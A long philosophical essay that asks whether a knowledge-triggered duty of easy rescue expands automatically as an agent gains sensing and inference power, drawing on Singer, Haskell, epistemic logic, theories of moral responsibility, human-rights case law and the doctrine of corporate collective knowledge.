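# Do duties to rescue people one knows to be in danger grow automatically with an agent's power to sense and infer?

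## The duty to rescue, its knowledge condition and the argument that it grows with capability

The duty of easy rescue is the moral duty to prevent serious harm to another person when one can do so with little sacrifice. Many people who accept this duty also limit it to those the agent knows to be in danger, so the agent need not go looking for them. A *knowledge-triggered duty* is one that arises only when the agent knows that someone is in danger. A *duty to search* would be a duty to find out whether anyone is in danger. The limit matters a great deal for ordinary people, because they rarely come across anyone in mortal danger and could spend their whole lives looking.

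According to the *expansion argument*, this limit gives little protection to a very capable agent. Capability here means both *sensing power*, which is how much information about the world an agent takes in, and *inference power*, which is how many correct conclusions it can draw from that information, and how reliably. An agent with plenty of both might be a person with good instruments, a hospital, a state, or a company whose software reads its customers' messages. According to the argument, such an agent cannot avoid knowing of many dangers, and so it acquires many duties to help. Its duties would grow automatically in the sense that they would increase without a new moral principle or a new role for the agent.

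### The drowning child and the usual conditions

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal into refugees. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, the Australian philosopher Peter Singer (1972) argued that people in rich countries were doing wrong by giving so little. In his example, a man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. Singer says the man ought to wade in and pull the child out, because muddy clothes hardly matter and the child's death would be very bad. Philosophers have argued over the case ever since, and The Tablet's *Should you save a child in danger?* (2026) reviews a whole book about it, David Edmonds's *Death in a Shallow Pond*.

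Singer gave a strong and a weaker version of the principle behind the case. The strong version says that anyone who can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance ought to do so. The weaker version says that anyone who can prevent something *very* bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do so, and it is enough for the pond case. Medical ethicists often appeal to the duty to rescue, and they usually work with something close to the weaker version. *Rescuing the duty to rescue* (Rulli and Millum, 2014) sets out the standard version, in which a person who can prevent a serious harm to another with minimal sacrifice has a moral duty to do so simply as a moral agent, whatever her job or her relation to the victim.

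The duty therefore has four usual conditions: the danger is serious, the agent is able to help, helping requires little sacrifice from the agent, and the agent knows of the danger. Writers disagree about how strict most of these conditions should be. Koplin, Savulescu and Vears (2020), in *Why genomics researchers are sometimes morally required to hunt for secondary findings*, count the risk of losing a limb, of long-term disability or of intense pain as serious enough, while some others in their field require an imminent threat of death or extreme harm. They also interpret the ability to help broadly, so phoning an ambulance for a hit-and-run victim counts as a rescue even though the paramedics save the victim.

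The most disputed condition is the limit on the rescuer's sacrifice. In his strong principle, Singer weighs the sacrifice only against the harm, so a great harm can justify a great sacrifice. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a milder version that requires only slight or at most moderate sacrifices. Giubilini, Douglas, Maslen and colleagues (2018) combine the two in *Quarantine, isolation and the duty of easy rescue in public health*, where the duty applies only if the sacrifice is bearable in itself and the benefit is large relative to it. Rulli and Millum doubt that the limit can be as low as "minimal". They point out that many people think a man should push his expensive sports car into the path of a train if that would save a child caught on the tracks.

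All of this concerns morality. The law in common-law countries is much less demanding. Weinrib (1980) explained in *The Case for a Duty to Rescue* that the common law imposes no duty to rescue unless the rescuer has a special relationship with the person in danger.

### Why knowledge is a condition, and why many people stop there

Formal statements of the duty often leave knowledge out. *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, for instance, states that X ought to perform an action if it would burden X only slightly and benefit Y greatly. Taken literally, that rule binds a walker who passes a pond where a child is drowning, hidden and silent behind the reeds. Few people would say that the walker did wrong. He was strong enough to wade in, and might even have done so on a whim, but he could not have done so *in order to* save a child he did not know was there.

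Philosophers can say either that the walker had no duty or that he had one and his ignorance excuses his failure to fulfil it. Singer's paper leaves room for the second description, since he distinguishes what people ought to do from what they reasonably believe they ought to do. The choice affects how to state the expansion argument. If ignorance only excuses, better senses remove excuses for neglecting duties the agent already had, rather than creating new duties. In practice the two descriptions differ little, because either way an agent that knows and does nothing is open to blame.

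Koplin and colleagues include the knowledge condition less directly. They measure the benefit of a rescue by its *expected* value (its size weighted by its probability), so an agent with little reason to think anyone is in danger has little reason to act. This makes the condition a matter of degree and leaves open how much confidence is enough.

Older examples give knowledge a larger role. Nix (2026), in *Addressing Incidental Findings in Neuroimaging Studies*, quotes three from the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham. A woman's headdress catches fire, and a man with water at hand looks on and laughs. A drunken man lies face down in a puddle, and another man leaves him there. A man carries a lighted candle towards a room where gunpowder lies scattered, and a bystander who knows about the powder lets him go in. Anyone present can see the danger in the first two cases. In the third, the bystander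 differs from the victim only in knowing about the powder, and could rescue him just by telling him. Agents with great power to sense and infer will often be in the same position, able to save someone with a brief warning.

Genome researchers have had to consider whether a duty to rescue should include a duty to find out who is in danger. A team that sequences a patient's genome to explain a kidney disease may happen to find a variant that threatens the heart. Many ethicists now think the team must disclose such a finding if it is serious and the patient can act on it, but far fewer think the team must search the other genes for such variants. Australia's national guidelines impose no obligation to look beyond the research question, and Nix reports that a US presidential bioethics commission took the same view.

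Three reasons recur in this debate for rejecting a duty to search for people in danger. The first is effort, since an open-ended duty to search would, as Koplin and colleagues put it, have people watching the nearest river for the rest of their days. The second is the freedom to pursue one's own aims, because a duty triggered by knowledge interrupts a life or a research project only now and then. The third is privacy. On the philosopher Henry Richardson's account, researchers owe participants disclosure as a kind of compensation for the privacy that participants have given up, and a wider search would intrude on them further.

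Koplin and colleagues argue that people sometimes ought to check whether someone is in danger. Suppose someone near a river hears a cry for help and thinks it equally likely to be a drowning or a prank. Koplin and colleagues think she ought to take the short walk to the bridge and check, just as she ought to throw a life preserver that has an even chance of reaching a swimmer. Nix replies that, in the case of brain scans, looking burdens researchers and alarms healthy participants. A defender of the expansion argument can concede that nobody has a duty to search. On this argument, the duty triggered by knowledge is light only because human beings know of few dangers they could easily avert. How many they know of depends on human eyes, ears and attention, and could change while the duty stayed the same.

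### The expansion argument

The argument has four premises.

1. An agent that knows someone is in serious danger, and can help at small cost, must help.
2. More sensing and inference power brings an agent more knowledge of people in danger, whether or not it looks for them.
3. Knowledge that an agent reaches by inference triggers the duty just as observation does.
4. The other conditions (serious danger, ability to help, small cost) still hold as the known cases multiply.

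Therefore an agent's duties to rescue grow with its sensing and inference power.

An invented case shows how the premises fit together. A man who lives above a harbour owns a pair of binoculars, and in one summer he sees two dinghies capsize. The next owner of the house is a keen sailor who has radar, a radio and a good understanding of the local tides, all for her own sailing. She sees more than he did and also infers more. For example, one dinghy went out at nine, has not answered the radio since, and would by now have met a strong offshore wind, so she concludes that it is drifting out to sea, though she cannot see it. In one summer she learns of forty boats in trouble without setting out to look for any.

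Premise 1 is the duty of easy rescue, restricted to people the agent knows to be in danger. Anyone who rejects it must also hold that the man with the binoculars owes the capsized sailors nothing, so their objection is to the duty of easy rescue in general rather than to the expansion argument in particular.

Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and research medicine offers some support for it. According to Nix, about 3 per cent of brain scans of apparently healthy volunteers in large population studies show an incidental finding, meaning something outside the study's aims that may matter to the volunteer's health. At that rate, a study of 10,000 people produces about 300 such findings. The researchers wanted to learn about the causes of disease, but their data also contained signs of possible danger to particular people. However, a shadow on a scan is often only a reason for suspicion, and somebody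 has to read the scan before anyone suspects anything. The argument therefore depends heavily on the words "whether or not it looks for them". If an agent must deliberately work through its information before it knows of a danger, then it has been searching, and the limit that the argument was meant to avoid still protects it.

The argument needs premise 3 because a capable agent would gain most of its additional knowledge by reasoning. If only witnessed danger counted, the sailor would have duties at most to the boats on her radar screen, and none to the drifting dinghy. Someone might reject the premise because inferred dangers are usually distant or indirect, or because inference is less certain than sight.

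The conclusion does not follow without premise 4, which is easy to overlook. Let *K* be the set of people whom the agent knows to be in serious danger, *H* the set of people it is able to help, and *C* the set of people it could help with little sacrifice. The agent has a duty of easy rescue to each person who belongs to all three sets, so the number of its duties is |*K* ∩ *H* ∩ *C*|. Premises 2 and 3 enlarge *K* but not *H* or *C*. If the sailor picks up a distress call from a ship a thousand miles away which other vessels are already answering, she knows of one more danger but has no further duty. Membership of *C* can also depend on the number of rescues, because forty rescues that would each require little sacrifice alone may require a great deal together, and a limit on total sacrifice would then exclude some of them.

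### Three readings of the conclusion

The claim that an agent's duties grow can mean at least three things: that the agent has *more occasions* to perform the same duty, that it carries a *heavier total burden*, or that it acquires a *new kind of duty*. People who argue about the claim may have different meanings in mind.

The four premises support only the claim about occasions. Under premise 1, an agent that knows of a serious danger and can avert it without much burden must do so. A more capable agent meets these conditions more often, but the duty itself stays the same. Koplin and colleagues describe a walker who meets the conditions ten times in ten days, each time finding a toddler at risk of drowning in a pond whom the walker can easily rescue. They hold that the walker must save the tenth child for the same reason as the first.

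The total burden of rescue is the number of rescues, *n*, multiplied by the average burden of each, *c*. Suppose the man with the binoculars had to row out to each of his two dinghies and spent six hours in all. The sailor needs three minutes to radio the lifeboat station, so her forty rescues take two hours. She has twenty times as many rescues to make but a third of the burden. If each call had also required an hour of follow-up, she would have spent 42 hours, and her burden would have been heavier than his. The premises don't establish which case is typical. Greater capability tends to lower *c* as well as raise *n*, and the total rises only if *n* grows by a larger factor than *c* shrinks.

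The fear of a heavier burden has real grounds. Rulli and Millum describe researchers in sub-Saharan Africa who could cheaply give antimalarial drugs to participants with cerebral malaria, then just as cheaply to many people in the surrounding population, and who could also send money to treat children elsewhere. *Re-asserting the Specialness of Health Care* objects more bluntly that an unqualified duty to prevent anything bad from happening to anybody would have people dashing about constantly. Both worries are about how many needs there are in the world, and they apply to an agent with great knowledge only if its rescues remain burdensome enough to add up.

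A new kind of duty needs a further moral premise. The sailor knows more than the man before her, but she has no duty to keep the radar running, watch it at night or risk her life at sea. Such duties do exist, but they usually rest on something other than knowledge. Lifeguards, as Rulli and Millum note, owe swimmers more than passers-by do, but they owe people in burning buildings no more than anyone else does. Rulli and Millum cite the profession's history, an implicit contract with society and the professional's choice of the role as grounds for such professional duties.

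Koplin and colleagues concede that genomic researchers may have no duty to search at present, and predict that they will acquire one as analysis becomes cheaper and its results more useful. But this new kind of duty depends on the principle that agents must sometimes look for people to rescue, which the expansion argument does not include.

### Singer, Haskell and action at a distance

The idea that technology enlarges what people owe to strangers predates the expansion argument, and a version of it appears in Singer's paper. He allowed that people might once have had good reason to put the poor of their own town before famine victims in India, because they could better judge what their neighbours needed and better provide it. But, he wrote, "instant communication and swift transportation have changed the situation". The remark covers two of the four conditions, since communication supplies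 knowledge and transport supplies the ability to help. Singer was especially firm about knowledge, arguing that newspapers and broadcasters had given the Bengal emergency so much publicity that no individual or government could claim to be unaware of it.

Singer thought that technology had left his principle unchanged but made it apply to more people, which is the "more occasions" reading. He also accepted a heavier burden, holding that in present conditions people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering. That burden follows from how much sacrifice his principle requires and how much suffering there is. Someone who believes in a milder duty could agree with him about the telegraph and the aeroplane without accepting it.

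The American historian Thomas Haskell examined the same connection as a historical question. Flynn (2017), in *Philosophers, Historians, and Suffering Strangers*, discusses the two writers together and quotes Haskell at length. Haskell wanted to explain, in his two-part 1985 essay *Capitalism and the Origins of the Humanitarian Sensibility*, why so many people in Britain and North America turned against slavery in the late eighteenth century, when earlier generations had seen it as a sad but unavoidable evil. He argued that long-distance trade had taught people to see their own acts as causes of distant effects, while mass petitions and boycotts gave them ways to intervene.

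Haskell illustrated the mechanism with what he called the case of the starving stranger. He and his reader both know that people in Bombay and elsewhere will die of hunger next week. Either of them could sell a car, buy an air ticket and save one of those people, but neither feels bound to do it. Haskell thought the sense of responsibility was still probably stronger than it had been before aeroplanes. He argued that new technology, in which he included new institutions, provides new ways of acting at a distance and so imposes "new occasions for the attribution of responsibility and guilt". In a later reply to critics, he imagined being able to save a life by pressing a button and said that people who did not press it would be monsters.

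Haskell's evidence concerns what people feel responsible for, so it cannot prove that they have a duty. People may feel responsible for less than they owe, or for more. Singer similarly argued that explaining how people came to draw the ordinary line between duty and charity does not justify drawing it there.

Even as psychology, the thesis supports the expansion argument less than it first seems to. In the case of the starving stranger, people already know of the suffering but feel almost no responsibility for it. Haskell listed four preconditions for coming to a stranger's aid. People must accept a moral rule that tells them to help strangers, see their own inaction as a cause of the suffering, see a way to stop it, and have a method so familiar, sure and easy that not using it would be a departure from routine. He assumes throughout that they know of the suffering, but he doesn't treat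 that knowledge as the trigger. On his account, they act once an ordinary means of helping becomes available. Haskell also thought that people never feel responsible for everything they could affect: "We always set limits that fall short of our power to intervene."

The blog post *Suffering strangers* (2005) discusses an effect that Haskell left in the background. The technology that lets people help at the click of a button also makes them aware of far more people who need help, which can leave them feeling powerless. The post cites two letters that the Boston abolitionist Wendell Phillips wrote on the same day in 1842. In one, he surveyed the world's oppressions and asked whether it ever seemed pointless to try to leave the world better than he had found it. In the other, he wondered whether the work was too great for anyone to attempt, and so hopeless. Phillips carried on, but his letters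 are a small piece of evidence that wider knowledge can weaken the will to help as well as strengthen it. Neither effect determines what he had a duty to do.

The historian David Brion Davis, Haskell's main opponent, objected that the starving stranger's misery has no apparent cause, whereas real misery often results from what governments and institutions have done. Flynn thinks the objection is partly right, and distinguishes appeals to people who can relieve suffering from appeals to people who are already contributing to it. The expansion argument is an appeal of the first kind, since it concerns agents that did not help cause the danger. An agent that did help cause it has a reason to act that does not depend on the duty of easy rescue.

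## What counts as knowing: stored data, available conclusions and drawn conclusions

The second premise of the expansion argument is that more power to sense and infer gives an agent more knowledge of people in danger. The extra power directly gives the agent more information and more ability to reason about it, but an agent can have everything it needs to reach a conclusion without reaching it. In an example from Diamantis's *Functional Corporate Knowledge* (2019), someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information she needs to say whether she has five dollars, but most people don't know the answer until they add up the sums and get $4.94.

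In an invented case with more at stake, an information company keeps records on houses for estate agents and answers householders' questions online. It stores three records about one house. The first is a manufacturer's notice recalling the furnace installed there, because a part can crack and leak exhaust gas. The second is a permit to seal the vents to save heat. The third is a resident's question about why she gets headaches at home that go away at work. None of these is alarming alone, but together they point to carbon monoxide, a gas without colour or smell that can kill people in their sleep. Suppose for now that the records leave no serious doubt, since uncertain conclusions raise separate problems. The company could save the resident by sending her one message.

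The company might be in any of four states:

1. It *holds the data* but could not reach the conclusion even if it tried. The permit sits under a plot number, the question sits in a chat log, and none of the company's programs can match them to the house.
2. The conclusion is *available*. A program would find the three records and report carbon monoxide if anyone asked whether the house was safe, but nobody has asked.
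3. The company has *drawn* the conclusion and stored it, but is not using it. The program ran last week for an insurer's survey and listed the danger in a file. When the resident writes again, nobody opens the file, and the reply recommends a better pillow.
4. The conclusion is *in use*. The warning is on the screen of whoever answers her.

Greater sensing power gives the company more data, and greater inference power makes more conclusions available to it. But the company won't draw any of those conclusions unless something starts the reasoning, such as a question, a schedule, or software that examines every record on arrival. Premise 2 therefore depends on one of two further claims: either an agent already knows whatever it could conclude, or capable agents in fact reason about most of what they store. Whether the first claim is true depends on what knowledge is.

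### Logics of knowledge

Logicians usually define knowledge in terms of *possible worlds*, meaning complete ways that things could be. An agent knows a statement φ, written Kφ, if φ is true in every world that the agent considers possible. Halpern and Pucella, in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, review this definition and the trouble it causes. One consequence is the *closure rule*:

(Kφ ∧ K(φ → ψ)) → Kψ

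An agent that knows φ, and knows that φ implies ψ, also knows ψ. If φ and "φ implies ψ" are both true in every world the agent considers possible, then ψ must be true in all those worlds too. The agent also knows every truth of pure logic, because those truths hold in every world. This result is called *logical omniscience*.

Let *r* stand for the recalled furnace, *v* for the sealed vents, *h* for the headaches and *c* for carbon monoxide in the house. Suppose the company also stores a safety manual containing the rule (*r* ∧ *v* ∧ *h*) → *c*. Since *c* is true in every world that fits both the records and the manual, the company knows *c* on the standard definition as soon as it holds the data, even if none of its programs could ever find it. By the same reasoning, anyone who knows a large number also knows its prime factors. Halpern and Pucella mention factoring as one reason the definition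 suits real agents badly, since some codes are secure only because codebreakers cannot factor large numbers.

The expansion argument cannot rely on logical omniscience, though its defenders might welcome a definition that closes the gap between information and knowledge. The argument says that duties grow with inference power as well as sensing power, but under logical omniscience better inference never adds knowledge. Two companies with the same records would know of exactly the same dangers, even if one had advanced software and the other had a filing cabinet.

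Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a narrower definition in 1988. In their *awareness logic*, each agent has a set A of statements it is aware of, and it explicitly knows φ only if Kφ holds and φ is in A. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* points out that the set can be arbitrary, which makes the logic flexible but leaves open what awareness is. Suppose awareness means having considered a question, and the company's form for every house has a box marked "carbon monoxide?" that nobody has filled in for this one. The company has considered the question, and the answer follows from its records, so it would, oddly, count as knowing the answer while the box was still blank. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability in a Logic of Awareness* (2025) avoids this result. In its logic, explicit knowledge requires both awareness and implicit knowledge (the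 Kφ of the standard definition), but the two together are not sufficient.

*Algorithmic knowledge*, which Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi introduced in 1994, takes into account the reasoning an agent must do. The agent has an algorithm that returns "Yes", "No" or "?" for any statement, and the agent knows φ if the algorithm returns "Yes" for φ. Under this definition alone, a program that answered "Yes" for every house would count as knowing of gas everywhere. Halpern and Pucella therefore single out *sound* algorithms, which return "Yes" only when φ is true in every world the agent considers possible. *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* describes a version that closely fits the furnace case, in which the agent starts from its observations and applies a fixed list of deduction rules. A company without the rule about vents would get "?" for *c* and so would not know of the gas.

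But the definition is still generous, because it covers whatever the algorithm *would* return. *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* describes explicit knowledge as the facts whose truth the agent can compute, so the company that has a suitable program knows of the gas even if it has never run the program on the house. An earlier definition by Moses is even looser. It requires only that some suitably fast algorithm exists, whether or not the agent has it, as *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* explains. On that definition, the company with inadequate software knows of the danger because a competitor's program could have found it.

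| State of the furnace conclusion | Standard logic | Awareness logic | Algorithmic knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data held only | Known | Known if the company has considered the question | Not known |
| Available | Known | Known if the company has considered the question | Known |
| Drawn but not in use | Known | Known | Known |
| In use | Known | Known | Known |

None of the three draws the line between available and drawn conclusions, where the dollars-and-cents example puts it, but logicians can. In the logic of *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018), an agent explicitly believes only what is in its store, so the company can believe *r*, *v* and *h* separately without believing all three together. More generally, Halpern and Pucella report a theorem that for any finite list of statements, each of the main approaches has a model in which the agent knows exactly those statements.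 (The approaches are no longer equivalent once an agent must consider at least one world possible, which matters particularly when probabilities are involved.) The logics make the options precise, but they cannot show which one matters for a duty to rescue.

The generous reading has some support. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests that much ordinary knowledge consists of having a method for answering questions in a reasonable time. Someone can know the rules of bridge without having worked out every ruling in advance. He also warns that logical omniscience can return if we assume that anyone who can compute two things efficiently can also compute their sum efficiently, because repeating such steps leads to a being that can compute anything. The company's records illustrate why this reasoning fails. The company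 may be able to check any one house in a second but not ten million houses before tonight, so it can have each conclusion available without having all of them available together.

### When the duty begins

A duty triggered by knowledge does not require anyone to ask questions, even ones they have a method for answering. If the company had to act on every available conclusion, it would have to run its program on every house, and that would be a search, even though the files are its own. An available conclusion therefore does not yet count as knowledge under premise 1.

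The line between available and drawn conclusions is not perfectly sharp. A walker who sees thrashing arms and hears choking must still infer that a child is drowning, and nobody would excuse him for failing to. But people draw conclusions like that immediately, without deciding to think about them. A clerk who read all three furnace records in one sitting would be close to the walker's position, but a company that holds the same records among ten million others is not.

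The stored warning is a harder case. We say that people know their own telephone numbers even when they are asleep, so in ordinary speech someone can know a thing without using that knowledge. There is also a moral reason to count the stored warning as knowledge. If someone at the company read it last week, the duty to alert the resident began then, and nothing has discharged it since. Forgetting a duty does not cancel it, though philosophers disagree about whether forgetting excuses the failure to perform it.

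The American philosopher George Sher argues against the excuse in his book *Who Knew?* (2009). He rejects what he calls the searchlight view, on which people are responsible only for what they are aware of doing. Neal Tognazzini's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes some of Sher's nine cases. Joliet hears noises downstairs, panics, and shoots her own son, believing he is a burglar. Julian, a ferry pilot, lets his mind wander to his girlfriend and runs onto rocks that are marked on his chart. Both seem responsible, although neither was aware of doing wrong.

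Intuitions about cases will not persuade a committed opponent, so Sher also examines the reasons for holding the searchlight view. One is that people deciding what to do can use only what they are aware of. Another is that blaming people for what they could not control seems unfair, and control seems to require awareness. Sher thinks both reasons confuse the agent's point of view with that of someone judging her afterwards, who can see what Joliet should have noticed. In Sher's own account, an agent is responsible for an unwitting wrong if she had evidence that it was wrong, if her failure to recognise this fell below an applicable standard, and if that failure came from the attitudes, dispositions and traits that make her who she is. Joliet meets the last condition because her failure came from her tendency to panic.

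On this account, agents should recognise whatever they both can recognise and need to recognise to fulfil their moral duties. More capable agents should therefore recognise more, which seems to be what the expansion argument needs. It probably is in the case of the stored warning, because the company already has a duty to the resident, it could easily open the file, and its failure to do so reflects how it habitually works.

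For available conclusions, it does matter whether ignorance removes the duty or only the blame, because Sher's standard presupposes a duty that recognition would help the agent fulfil. Joliet had a duty not to shoot innocent people whether or not she knew who was downstairs. But if a duty to rescue begins only with knowledge, a company that has drawn no conclusion does not yet have a duty that recognition could help it fulfil. If instead everyone has the duty all along and ignorance merely excuses failing to fulfil it, Sher's standard applies to available conclusions too, and ignorance excuses less as the agent becomes more capable.

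The best reply to Sher comes from Michael Zimmerman, one of the philosophers he criticises. Robichaud (2025), reviewing Zimmerman's 2022 book *Ignorance and Moral Responsibility*, ranks him among the most prominent figures in the debate. Zimmerman argues that ignorant wrongdoers are blameworthy only if they are to blame for their ignorance, and that this blame must trace back to something they did while aware that it was wrong. The reply is powerful because saying "she should have known" only identifies a second rule that the agent broke without realising. Sher acknowledges this problem and tries to solve it by appealing to the agent's character, but it is doubtful that this works, since people don't choose character traits such as a tendency to panic.

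On Zimmerman's view, the forgetful company could still bear some blame. If its managers knew that warnings went into files no one read and chose to leave things as they were, blame can trace back to that decision. The review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises a doubt about the whole dispute, because "responsible" has several meanings. Julian may deserve to lose his licence without deserving his friends' resentment. Similarly, a regulator could order the company to fix its files even if no one there deserves blame.

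### What the law says an agent ought to have known

Lawyers distinguish actual knowledge from *constructive knowledge*, which CMS's *Q & A on company liability for wrongful acts of employees* defines as what someone ought to have known. The law treats an agent with constructive knowledge as though it had drawn the conclusion, even if it had not. The Q & A lists "blind-eye" knowledge separately, for people who deliberately avoid confirming a suspicion.

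The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) applied the idea to the rescue of people in danger. A London teacher, Paget-Lewis, became fixated on a pupil, Ahmet Osman. He photographed the boy, gave him gifts and took his name. School files were stolen, graffiti appeared nearby, and the Osmans' home and property were repeatedly vandalised between May and November 1987. In March 1988 Paget-Lewis shot Ahmet and killed his father, Ali. The family said the police had plenty of warning and had breached their duty to protect life.

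The Court ruled that the police breach this duty if they "knew or ought to have known" that an identified person's life was at real and immediate risk from someone else's criminal acts, and failed to take measures within their powers that might reasonably have been expected to avoid that risk. It rejected the British government's argument that only gross negligence or wilful disregard would breach the duty. But it ruled that the duty must not place an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, and that the police must respect the rights of suspects.

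*Osman* resembles the furnace case, since the police held many separate pieces of information that together looked ominous in hindsight. The Court concluded that the police neither knew nor ought to have known at the time of a real and immediate risk to life. No evidence tied Paget-Lewis to the vandalism, a psychiatrist had examined him three times and found no mental illness, and a detective who reviewed the complete file in December 1987 found no grounds for charging him. According to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Osman v. United Kingdom*, the vote on the right to life was seventeen to three.

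Giles Van Colle was due to testify against a former employee accused of a minor theft, who threatened and then killed him. The House of Lords found for the police in *Chief Constable of the Hertfordshire Police v Van Colle* (2008). Lord Phillips noted that "ought to have known" was ambiguous. It could mean what the police "ought to have appreciated on the information available to them", or what they would have learned if they had investigated diligently. He thought the Strasbourg court had meant the former. In this section's terms, he read the test as covering available conclusions but not imposing a duty to search. Lord Bingham likewise disregarded a fire in Van Colle's car that nobody had reported to the detective, and added that it would be unrealistic to expect a petty theft to be investigated like a murder.

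Even on the narrower reading, the test reaches further than premise 1, because it covers conclusions that the police have not drawn. As inference power grows, an authority could draw warnings from more of its stored data. The word "ought" keeps the legal duty from growing automatically as a result, because a court must decide that it was reasonable to expect a police force to draw the conclusion before it can find that the force had constructive knowledge. The legal scholar Vladislava Stoyanova argues in *Fault, Knowledge and Risk within the Framework of Positive Obligations* that such findings are "imbued with normative considerations", including a concern not to burden the state unreasonably.

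This question already arises in policing. Kent, Fazel and colleagues (2026), in *Risk assessment tools in policing contexts*, cite a review of 31 studies as evidence that tools for predicting offending are generally more accurate than unaided human judgement. They also discuss a questionnaire that British police use in domestic abuse cases. In one study, officers' predictions based on it were not much better than chance. A future court could decide that a force with a good tool should have used it on its files, or that the cost, errors and intrusion were too great. Judges may well raise the standard eventually, as they tend to when a precaution becomes cheap. But a court could refuse to make each increase, so the duty would not grow automatically with capability.

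### When an organisation knows

We have so far treated the information company as a single agent. Suppose instead that an engineer received the recall notice, a clerk received the permit, and someone on the help desk received the question. If none of them has seen all three records, did the company know about the danger?

The traditional American rule of *respondeat superior* attributes employees' acts and knowledge to their employer, but it does not combine what different employees know. Diamantis explains that, where a crime requires knowledge, prosecutors must find one employee who had all of it. A company could therefore stay ignorant by dividing its work finely enough.

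The First Circuit took the opposite approach in *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A* (1987). According to Quimbee's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A*, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions, each time by cashing two to four smaller cheques at once. The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but did not. The trial judge told the jury that if three employees each knew one part of the reporting requirement, "the bank knows them all". The First Circuit upheld the instruction. Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) reports that some courts have since endorsed adding up employees' knowledge, but that the approach is far from universally accepted.

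Adding up knowledge in this way resembles logical omniscience. It credits an organisation with whatever would follow if all its members pooled what they know, whether or not they ever do. The bank objected that it could now be guilty of a crime merely for having poor internal communications. NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* cites several critics who complain that the rule in effect punishes negligence. Elliott, in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm*, gives the example of a tax firm that files a false return because the one employee who knew of the error was off sick. It seems wrong to say that the firm knowingly lied. Other courts require a link between the people who know and the people who act. In *Jackson v. Abernathy*, a securities fraud case, a federal appeal court held that employees' knowledge of misconduct was not enough without some connection between those employees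 and the company's public statements (Proskauer, *Corporate Scienter Requires Link Between Employees with Knowledge and the Alleged Misstatements*).

Two proposals lie between these extremes. Elliott would ask whether the organisation's internal controls could capture the kinds of information that the law requires it to act on. The bank's controls flagged only single transactions above $10,000, so they could never have caught a customer who split his transactions into smaller ones. Diamantis would make corporate knowledge depend on how much effort it would take to manage the information and how obvious the conclusion would be to similar companies. Managing the furnace records would take little effort if they were all in one searchable database, and the conclusion would be obvious if other companies routinely made the same check. Under this test, companies would count as knowing steadily more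 as computing became cheaper. But Diamantis intends the test to give companies the right incentives to process information, so this growth would again come from a legal choice.

None of these rules quite fits a moral duty to rescue, which depends on whether the organisation could have acted in response to the danger. A more natural standard is that an organisation knows of a danger when some person or machine in it has drawn the conclusion and the organisation would normally pass that conclusion to someone who can help. If the program checks every house overnight and sends its warnings to a safety desk, the company knows about the furnace, even if the desk is empty that morning. If the program leaves a score in a technical log that no one has the job of reading, it is much less clear that the company knows. A weakness of this standard is that a company could keep itself ignorant by making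 sure that nobody has that job.

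## Whether a capable agent can avoid knowing

Premise 2 of the expansion argument implies that a capable agent will find it hard to avoid knowing about people in danger, because it will learn of them whether or not it looks. The difficulty depends on how much the agent must understand to do its ordinary work. The agent's reasons for staying ignorant also matter, because ignorance does not always excuse an agent.

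### Why ordinary work can bring knowledge of danger

Premise 2 is most plausible for systems that must understand people to serve them. A translation service that does more than swap each word for its dictionary equivalent has to work out who did what to whom and what the writer means. Suppose a woman asks such a service to translate a message to her sister, saying that her husband has bought a gun and says she "won't see Sunday". The service has to recognise a death threat to find the right idiom in the other language. Nobody told it to look for danger, but it drew the conclusion because the task required it. A better translator would draw such conclusions more often.

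The help desk in the furnace case is in a similar position. Anyone competent to answer the resident's question about her headaches will wonder what is in the house but not in the office, and will soon think of exhaust gas.

Suppose the company would rather not know, and instructs its software not to draw conclusions about danger. To follow this instruction, the software must detect when its reasoning is heading towards such a conclusion, and by then it has partly drawn it. Companies face a similar problem in practice when they try to keep images of child sexual abuse out of their AI training data, because they have to recognise the images to remove them. American companies report such images to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, Amazon's AI division filed more than 1.1 million reports in 2025 about suspected images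 in training data. None of the reports included usable information about an offender or a victim, so knowing about the images did not enable Amazon to rescue a particular child.

But the difficulty arises only for filters that sort information by its meaning. A postal worker who sorts letters by postcode learns nothing about any threats inside them. The information company could likewise delete every question after a day, or store questions under numbers that it cannot match to addresses. Such filters remove warnings along with everything else, so nobody has to recognise a warning to remove it.

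### How many combinations an agent can examine

A danger that shows up only when several records are combined is much easier to miss. A store of *n* records contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and *n*(*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/6 triples. The table gives these counts for a million records, and the time a computer would need to examine every combination at a billion per second.

| Records taken together | Number of combinations | Time needed |
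|---|---|---|
| Two | 5 × 10¹¹ | 8 minutes |
| Three | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 5.3 years |
| Four | 4.2 × 10²² | 1.3 million years |

The furnace warning needed three records, so a company that relied on this method might find it five years too late. Greater capability doesn't necessarily help. Ten times as many records contain about a thousand times as many triples. If the company's computer also became ten times faster, examining them all would take a hundred times longer, or about 530 years. The company would examine more combinations each day, but a smaller share of the total.

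A defender of premise 2 can reply that no sensible program works this way. Suppose the million records concern 100,000 houses, with ten records each. If the program sorts them by address and compares only records about the same house, it examines 120 triples per house, or 12 million in all, which would take about a hundredth of a second. An AI system that has learned which facts tend to matter together can take similar shortcuts without a fixed rule.

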